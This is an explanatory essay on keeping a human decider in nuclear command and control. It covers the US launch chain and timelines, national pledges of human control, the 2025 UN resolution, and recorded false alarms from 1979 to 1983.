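# Why nuclear use should require a human decider: four reasons and what each demands

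## The nuclear decision chain and the four reasons for keeping a human in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. Nine states have nuclear weapons. According to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, in every known case a national leader or group of leaders makes the decision and a human chain of command carries it to the launchers. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that seven of the nine have publicly affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Human control has drawn more attention as armed forces bring artificial intelligence into the systems around the decision.

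People give four reasons why a human should decide on nuclear use: people catch errors, someone must bear moral responsibility, only certain people hold the political authority, and people hold back from nuclear use in a way machines may not. Each reason depends on a person being involved somewhere between the first sensor reading and the turning of the launch keys, but whether a person will actually make the decision is a separate question.

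### From detection to launch

The American chain is the best documented. It runs on about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The chain must ensure that the weapons always launch when the president orders it and never launch otherwise. Cortino and Murphy (2026) call these conflicting demands "always/never" in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

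Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to three headquarters: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what follows, drawing partly on interviews with former officials. Warning crews tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

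Software has done part of this work for decades. Early-warning radars in the 1960s automatically filtered cluttered returns, and satellites in the 1970s matched missile plumes to known infrared signatures (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). People interpret the results. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes how analysts weigh the data against the international situation. A warning counts as a viable threat only if two sources working on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, both show it. This rule is meant to provide an independent check, meaning one that uses information or reasoning whose failures are unrelated to those of the system it checks.

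If the warning holds up, officers convene a conference over secure lines and add people in order of seniority. In a sudden, massive attack, they would probably skip this sequence and connect the president immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defense secretary would take part, along with military advisers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They describe the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. Any of these people might be unreachable in an emergency, and the president need not take their advice.

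Planners at Strategic Command prepare strike options long before a crisis and keep them current. Lawyers review the plans, and a military aide carries a summary, the "black book", wherever the president goes. Staff shortened the book after Jimmy Carter complained that he could not use it quickly, and a later aide compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu. Planners can also build a new option during a crisis, though only a small one if time is short. The president can always choose to do nothing.

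Under US rules, only the president can authorize a nuclear strike, and does so by reading out a code from a plastic card. The code proves the president's identity but does not launch the weapons. The Pentagon command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with sealed ones in their own safes. On a missile submarine, four people must take part in a launch. On land, five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

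Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders would move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, rather than follow a fixed sequence toward launch. In their view, a launch is a possible outcome but never the default. How much leaders can go back and forth depends on how much time they have.

### The clock in a launch-on-warning case

Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Many American writers call it "launch under attack". The question arises mainly because Minuteman missiles sit in fixed silos. Bombers can take off and submarines at sea are hard to find, but a missile in a silo under attack will probably be destroyed unless it is launched first.

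A missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to reach the continental United States, according to Dumbacher in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* and most other writers. A 1975 report from the RAND research institute, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the interval between a presidential decision and Minuteman missiles at high altitude at "about seven minutes". The president would therefore have to decide by about the twenty-third minute for the American missiles to get clear in time. The other times in the table follow Knight-Boyle.

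| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites register the launch | Sensors and ground stations |
| Next few minutes | First statement of confidence; possibly a call to the president | Warning crews and their commanders |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | Radar crews and analysts |
| Up to about 23 | Conference, briefing on options, decision | President and advisers |
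| About 24 | Launch message goes out | Pentagon command center |
| About 26 | First Minuteman missiles fire | Launch crews |
| About 30 | Enemy warheads land | |

Most of the thirteen minutes between the radar reading and the last useful order go to tasks other than deciding. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles, and finds that the president has two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes, but those start when the president first hears of a possible attack, so they include the briefing. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes. All of these figures assume missiles flying from another continent. For weapons launched from submarines or from within the region, Hays estimates only minutes of warning in total.

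Experts disagree about how much this case should count. Chambers and colleagues think a massive strike on the silos is extremely unlikely, and note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. The president can "ride out" the attack, since the submarines would survive to retaliate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks. But William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina have written that US policy is "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Michael Hayden, a retired general quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New Interactive*, described the system as built for "speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

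The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A president may lawfully wait, and the occasion may never come, but neither point settles how free a president would feel to wait with a few minutes left and several hundred missiles about to be lost. Launch on warning is best treated as the hardest test of any reason for having a human decide, not as the typical nuclear decision.

### In the loop, on the loop, and nominal final approval

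Two phrases from the debate on autonomous weapons now dominate discussion of nuclear weapons. A human is "in the loop" if the action cannot proceed without a person's authorization, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but a person watching can stop it. The present American chain has humans in the loop at several points. In an on-the-loop version, a computer would send the launch message at a set time unless an officer cancelled it.

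Both phrases concern who can block the action, not what that person knows or how long he or she has. It is also unsettled how far "the loop" extends. Lin observes that it plainly includes the decision to launch, but that governments have not made clear whether it includes assessing early-warning data or drafting recommendations.

Suppose a leader is woken at night. Software has analyzed satellite and radar data, concluded that an attack is under way and worked out a response. A screen shows the conclusion, marked "high confidence", and a single recommended option. The advisers on the call have only the same screen to go on, because no separate team has examined the data. With four minutes left and everyone on the call waiting for a yes, the leader approves the option.

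This is a nominal final approval, meaning that a human must say "yes" before launch but has little time, no independent information and no realistic chance of refusing. The scene expands on a case Lin sketches, in which an entirely automated chain ends in a recommendation to the national leader. Lin grants that this technically keeps a human in the loop but finds it "hardly reassuring", since the leader has only the information the machine supplies. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, would make the problem worse.

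No government is known to run its nuclear forces this way. The American chain still includes analysts, two kinds of sensor and a conference. Yet a leader could come close to that scene even if no one automates the launch. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the Air Force was developing a display to give presidents a better picture than a voice call can. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop. Later that year Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any state meant to put AI directly into NC3. He was more worried about the intelligence and surveillance systems next to it, because leaders might act on their output without knowing that AI had shaped it.

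### Four reasons, four kinds of claim

The error-catching reason is that people in the chain can recognize a false warning or a bad recommendation and stop it before a launch. Dumbacher means this when she calls the president the "final check" on the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their machines. This is a claim about how well people perform, so it could be false, or true of some people and not others.

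Responsibility is a moral reason for keeping a human in the chain. On this view, a decision that may kill millions must belong to someone who can be blamed for it, and a machine cannot be blamed in the relevant sense. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions of moral responsibility for it.

The legitimacy reason concerns who has the authority to order nuclear use. A state's constitution, laws and customs give that authority to particular officeholders, and a computer or a colonel does not gain it by being good at the job. Chambers and colleagues therefore credit the US law on presidential succession with ensuring that there is always "a legitimate decision maker" to give the order.

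The final reason, restraint, is a claim about psychology and norms. People dread nuclear war and may hold back from starting one even when a calculation favors it, and a machine may have no such dread. Lin writes that wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in these decisions, and that people who feel no horror at the consequences are probably the wrong ones to make them. Scholars also describe a nuclear taboo, a shared norm that treats any use of nuclear weapons as wrong or unthinkable, regardless of the calculated consequences.

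Writers often combine these reasons. Cortino and Murphy explain "human in the loop" as the idea that humans are the "authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker", which joins legitimacy and responsibility. Shanahan lists causal reasoning, common sense, emotional awareness and moral judgment as what sets humans apart, which covers at least three of the four reasons. Such statements may well be right, but their parts have to be tested separately because each requires different evidence.

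The four reasons for keeping a human in the decision depend on different kinds of evidence. If engineers built a warning system that made fewer mistakes than any human crew, the case for human error-catching would be seriously weakened. The argument from legitimacy would be unaffected, because accuracy doesn't confer legal authority, and most philosophers concerned with responsibility would not change their minds either. If historians showed that past leaders had come much closer to using nuclear weapons than their speeches suggested, the case from restraint would weaken, but the law would stay the same. The evidence on error-catching therefore comes from records of false alarms and experiments on people working with machines. The case from responsibility rests mostly on arguments about what a person must know and control before blame is fair. Statutes, directives and institutional history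 show who holds authority. Restraint can be studied only indirectly, through archives, surveys, war games and simulations with AI models, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### What to ask of each reason

The same four questions apply to each of the four reasons. One is which person the reason requires. The American chain includes a warning analyst, the head of Strategic Command, the president and a launch officer, so a pledge to keep "a human" in it does not specify which one.

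Another question is when that person has to act. Questioning a sensor reading in the fifth minute is a different job from choosing a strike option in the twentieth or turning a key in the twenty-sixth.

We must also ask what information, how much time and what power to refuse the person needs, because someone can have one of these without the others. Officers at the command center can see the warning data and question an order, and they have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful one. Launch officers have the same duty, but Knight-Boyle notes that they would have effectively no context for the order, and so no basis for judging whether it was lawful. A president has full power to refuse but may have three minutes to decide.

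The remaining question is whether a nominal final approval would be enough. The leader in the scene above has one screen, one option and four minutes. If that leader already provides everything a given reason requires, a state can satisfy that reason while automating nearly all the rest of the chain.

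## What governments have pledged and the reasons their wording implies

The seven nuclear-armed states that have pledged human control have mostly not explained why, but differences in the wording of their pledges give some idea of what each government thinks the human is for. Scholars of automated decisions, from welfare payments to drone strikes, have developed ways to interpret such pledges.

### Why the purpose matters

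In 2023 the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued that people who call for "meaningful human control" of AI usually leave out its purpose. They debate who should have control and at what stage, but they can't answer either question until someone states what the control should achieve. She described five purposes.

If the purpose is safety and precision, a human belongs in the process because a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. The right role for the person is then whichever one leads to the fewest mistakes in tests, even if that is an overseer with no final say.

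An institution that wants to know whom to hold responsible has more freedom, because it can assign the role almost anywhere, even arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. Davidovic distinguishes responsibility from accountability, which sometimes requires only an explanation of why a system chose one outcome over another. Software can supply that explanation, but nobody can yet hold it responsible in any meaningful sense.

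Davidovic groups morality and dignity together. Some critics of autonomous weapons think machines lack the moral reasoning that could justify killing, while others think being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity. On most accounts of dignity, a human has to be the last link before the death, so a human analyst earlier in the process would not be enough.

People affected by a decision may also need to understand it well enough to accept or challenge it. Davidovic calls this purpose democratic engagement and consent, and under it some of the control belongs to those people rather than to the operator. Her remaining purpose, institutional stability, requires only the appearance of human control. For example, a backup driver in a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer.

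Her purposes only partly match the four reasons for a human nuclear decision. Safety corresponds to error-catching, and responsibility appears on both lists. Legitimacy is a looser match for democratic engagement, because a president's authority comes from the office and not from the consent of the people the missiles would hit. Restraint overlaps with her point about moral reasoning. Institutional stability matches none of the four, but it matters when reading official pledges, since a government may promise human control mainly to reassure allies, rivals or voters.

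Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, separates the purposes, types and targets of human engagement, according to a summary from PRIO (2025), her research institute in Oslo. She argues that policymakers should state why they want a human involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what exactly the policy governs. Otherwise, she warns, their proposals may stay "aspirational rather than actionable". Nuclear pledges vary in all three respects. Governments write of "control", "involvement", "oversight" or a human "in the loop", and apply these words to different parts of the chain leading to nuclear use.

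### Real and apparent roles

Law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly complain in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person should do. They identify nine roles. A person may correct the system's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take the blame. A person may also slow the process down, link the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or "stand in" as proof that someone has done something about automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins.

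Some of these roles have little to do with accuracy, and even a person who improves accuracy may not improve it enough. Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when it worked alone, and 44 percent were still wrong with a human reviewer.

The blame-taking role is more directly relevant to nuclear pledges. Crootof and her colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. But an institution can also blame someone who has none of these, a "liability sponge" in a term from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its new navigation system let crew members transfer steering control without realizing it. The US Navy charged the captain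 with homicide, then paid to install a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

One reason to have a human decide on nuclear use could simply be to slow the decision down, which the three professors call a "friction" role. Much of the harm that algorithms do comes from their speed, and a person who must read, ask and reply adds delay. In a launch-on-warning case, however, military planners try to remove that delay.

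In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether a human is in the loop or only appears to be. They describe supposedly automatic systems whose work people secretly do, and the opposite case, "skeuomorphic humanity", in which a human seems to be deciding but a machine has full control. They count a person as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful discretion over the particular case. They cite European data-protection guidance that similarly requires the overseer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

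A nominal final approval is close to skeuomorphic humanity, though not a perfect example, because the leader could lawfully refuse. Brennan-Marquez and his colleagues acknowledge that real cases are a matter of degree, and their worry about democratic oversight still applies here. Citizens who believe that a person is deciding have no reason to ask whether they would accept a machine doing it, and a government's pledge is one of their main sources of information.

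### Which part of the chain must be human

The Arms Control Association has collected most of the national pledges. In the table, "none stated" means the wording implies no reason.

| Statement | What must be human | Reason the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, defense AI strategy, June 2022 | Control of the weapons | Legitimacy |
| US, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Legitimacy, some error-catching |
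| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Legitimacy, some error-catching |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Executing the president's decision | Legitimacy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision | None stated |
| Russia, comments to the UN on military AI | The decision to use force of any kind | Responsibility |
| Pakistan, comments to the UN on military AI | The decision | None stated |
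| China, arms control white paper, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" and control of weapons systems | Responsibility, preventing unauthorized acts |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Control and oversight of the whole NC3 system | Error-catching |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | None stated |
| US report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Legitimacy, some error-catching |
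| Russia, report on the same treaty, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Legitimacy, judgment |

In a joint paper submitted to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise covers both telling the leader what is happening and carrying out the order. The three governments do not state that a human must make the decision itself, presumably because they take it for granted.

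In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but left out everything before and after it. A state could keep that promise even if software assessed the warning, drafted the only option and sent the launch message, as long as the leader approved the option before the message was sent. India's pledge has the same gap. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. "Decisions" could cover more than use, but he did not list which ones he meant.

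In section 1638, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The principle covers actions that carry out the president's decision, such as turning a launch key. It does not extend to the earlier work that informs the decision, such as an analyst's judgment of a radar track or the briefing the president hears.

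The part about informing the decision is the most demanding in the Western formula, because false warnings enter the chain at this stage, so a person able to catch them must be involved in it. It is also the least clear, because the three governments promised human involvement only in "critical" actions and did not define the word. They have not said publicly, for example, whether the automatic filtering of radar returns is critical.

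It is also unclear what "in the loop" means when a warning center informs the president. The Pentagon's 2012 definition covers weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize specific targets, but nobody authorizes anything at the warning stage. There, the phrase could refer to an analyst who examines the raw data and can reject the warning, or to an officer who reads the computer's conclusion over the telephone.

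The Trump administration has kept most of the 2022 language. In its May 2026 report, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Biden administration had promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a human in the loop for all *actions* critical to those decisions. The new phrase rules out exceptions for unusual circumstances, but it no longer refers to each critical action, so one person at each stage might be enough. The drafters may not have intended any change in meaning.

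### Authority in the Western pledges

Britain's pledge shows its reason most clearly. The government's 2022 defense AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. The word "political" implies control by ministers who answer to Parliament, not by a general or a radar operator, so the pledge is a claim about who has the right to decide.

The British government also promised to keep human control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording does not rule out AI in those systems, but it requires human control however accurate the machines are. If the government's reason were to catch errors, the requirement would have to depend on that accuracy.

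American officials show the same concern by naming the president. Both the 2022 review and the 2026 report are about informing and executing the president's decisions, which the other humans in the chain serve. France uses the more abstract word "sovereign", and its 2026 treaty report puts the pledge under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

The drafters may have used a familiar phrase without having machines in mind, since politicians have long contrasted political control with military control. Even on this more modest reading, the phrase would commit Britain to more than having some human present.

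### Responsibility in the Chinese and Russian statements

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", which matches the responsibility reason. In the same sentence, China gave a second reason for keeping weapons systems under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". Such actions could come from a faulty machine or a disobedient officer, so this wording fits both the safety and legitimacy reasons. The sentence covers "all relevant weapons systems" and is not specifically about nuclear ones.

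Russia, too, has been clearest about responsibility when discussing weapons in general. In comments responding to a 2024 UN resolution on military AI, it said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for a decision to use force. In its report for the 2026 treaty conference, Russia instead said that human "involvement and judgment" play a decisive role in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The mention of leaders suggests that authority is the reason, while "judgment" could refer to catching errors or to restraint. These Russian statements are available in English only as unofficial machine translations, so any single word is weak evidence of Russia's reasons.

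Neither government has explained what taking responsibility involves. It might mean understanding and controlling the decision, or only answering for it afterwards. A leader who approves a machine's recommendation after four minutes can still answer for it, as the captain of the McCain did. The official statements do not address the moral question of whether anyone could fairly blame that leader.

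### Accident and error at the United Nations

Non-nuclear states have explained their reasons more openly. On December 1, 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23) became the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Member states demanded human control and oversight over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

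The preamble is mostly about what could go wrong. Member states listed malfunction, intrusion by outsiders, automation bias and "hallucinations" (false outputs that an AI system presents as fact), and feared that these could lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". Of these three kinds of use, only unauthorized use has much to do with legitimacy, and the Assembly did not mention moral blame.

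The Assembly also expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows", which goes somewhat beyond the risk of error. Mexico, the resolution's sponsor, has since developed the point. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, that fast AI processing could leave less room for deliberation and for calming a crisis. This argument for slowing decisions down comes closer to the restraint reason than anything the nuclear-armed states have pledged. None of them has written that people should decide because people are more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Saying so would be awkward, since nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that a state's leaders might use them.

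At least one supporter of the resolution did not accept its account of the danger. Switzerland voted for the text but abstained on one paragraph of the preamble. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the Swiss delegate's explanation after the committee vote. The delegate thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. The delegate also regretted that the drafters had not considered what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular.

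### Votes, negotiations and motives

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Several of these states had already promised much of what the resolution asks for. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for Britain and the United States as well, France complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the three governments' 2022 commitment to human control. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves, according to RSIS. Pakistan objected that the resolution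 covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how states manage and disclose their nuclear command systems.

We can therefore infer little from the votes about whether these governments believe in human control. They could accept the principle and still not want other states to define it or ask for proof. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The US delegation said it feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. That explanation fits a desire to protect US freedom to develop AI better than it fits a changed view of who should launch missiles.

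Negotiation also shaped the resolution the Assembly adopted. Switzerland praised Mexico for narrowing the text to win broader support. Egypt, which also voted for it, regretted that the text had lost so much of its original ambition and noted that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. A phrase in the resolution may reflect what 118 governments could tolerate more than what any one of them thinks. The same must be true, to a smaller degree, of a sentence that the United States, Britain and France wrote together.

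Statements after summits are even harder to interpret. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version would cover far more decisions than the 2024 statement did, but it would only require humans to be involved in those decisions, which is weaker than requiring them to have control.

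At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Which pledges a nominal final approval would satisfy

In the earlier example, a leader has a single screen, one recommended option and four minutes. That leader's "yes" would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement and India's pledge, because a human would formally have made the decision. It would satisfy section 1638 as long as human crews then turned the keys. China could say that a human had taken ultimate responsibility. Britain could claim political control if the prime minister gave the approval, although a critic could fairly reply that someone with no realistic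 chance of refusing has very little control.

The 2022 joint paper is harder to satisfy. In the imagined case, no separate team had examined the warning data. If assessing a warning counts as a critical action, the three governments would have broken their promise before the leader woke up. The General Assembly's demand for oversight of the whole system would probably be unmet for the same reason. It is less clear whether the case violates the Assembly's narrower request that AI not initiate a decision autonomously, because the software only makes a recommendation.

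Of the nuclear-armed states covered here, only Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful" human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it attributed that wording to other states' commitments. On any ordinary understanding, "meaningful" excludes nominal approval. But Pakistan did not define the word, and Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not currently discussing how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

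## What recorded false alarms show about who catches errors

Past false alarms are the most direct evidence for the error-catching reason. Four are documented in detail: two in the United States, in November 1979 and June 1980, one in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and one in Russia in January 1995. Each time, people rejected the warning before anyone launched a weapon. (Lists of nuclear close calls often include the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, but its officers were not responding to a warning system, so that case is evidence about restraint.) To judge the error-catching reason, we need to know who rejected each warning and how they knew it was false.

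### How often alarms occurred

After the June 1980 alarms, US Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference added the president.

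In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They held four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months, and they had never held a missile attack conference.

In these events, the sensors had usually picked up something real, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket engine, rather than malfunctioned. One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise. Another, on October 3, 1979, began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five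 minutes".

The counts leave out false information sent out by the computers and communications equipment of NORAD, the warning command. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but nobody recorded the incidents before June 1980.

Duty officers could detect such errors by comparing NORAD's computed analysis with sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also sent its analysis to the other three.

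| Alarm | What the machines reported | Who doubted it, and why | Time taken to judge it false | How far up it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack | Officers at the command posts; satellites and radars showed nothing | Under 6 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| June 3, 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Officers at the command posts; sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense | Minutes, but 33 to end the alert | Threat assessment conference, perhaps the national security adviser |
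| September 1983 | 5 missiles | The officer checking satellite warnings; too few missiles, and a system he distrusted | Under 5 minutes | General Staff |
| January 1995 | 1 missile | Early-warning officers; the rocket was heading away from Russia | Minutes | Disputed |

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack and automatically passed the warning to other command centers, because test software that simulated an attack had entered the live system. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed readings that did not fit. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, although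 the radars and satellites were all working normally and had detected none.

The officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes and never brought in the president. By then, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, although Forden reports that missile crews received a preliminary warning.

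NORAD officers later told Senator Hart in a briefing that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start (summarized in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions*, 2012). The officers had a reputation to protect, but their account fits Brown's timeline.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first reading, false missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display too, and a later count showed 220 that had supposedly landed.

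The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed blank because they received their data by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

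Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that they had doubted the alarm because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different figures. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the equipment had failed, that people had corrected the error, and that the United States had come nowhere near launching.

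Podvig (2023) gives the people involved less credit. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD assessed the information as false fifteen minutes into the incident, yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. The senators described the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and asks why nobody ended the incident earlier.

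The false numbers returned on June 6, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault. SAC crews started their aircraft engines again. This time officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Podvig concludes that operators followed their checklists and gave too much weight to a display that their own sensors contradicted. His account is compatible with the senators' because officers recognized the error within minutes, but their procedures continued anyway. Before the false alarm, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data.

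One story suggests that an alarm nearly reached the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes it from a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. In the memoir, Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and eventually reports 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski is convinced that the United States must strike back. He is a minute away from calling Carter when Odom calls again to say that other warning systems show no launches.

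The Archive dates this call to November 1979, but Forden puts that month's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour of the call much better. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memories, so the details are uncertain. In Gates's version, Brzezinski waits for confirmation, but he believes the alarm, and the correction comes from the warning system.

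### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. The system reported one American launch and then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that it rated the alert's reliability "highest". In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

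Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and by then the alert had gone automatically to the General Staff. He was not sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed without an explosion, and thirty years later he said the odds had been 50-50.

Petrov gave different reasons in different interviews. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. He knew the system had flaws. The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, which he doubted was possible under the circumstances. Another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but his instructions required him to rely on the computer. We cannot tell which of these reasons was decisive, and he may not have known himself.

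Only the other operators' report was independent evidence of what was happening that night. The argument from five missiles worked because the fault happened to produce a small number. Forden suggests that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

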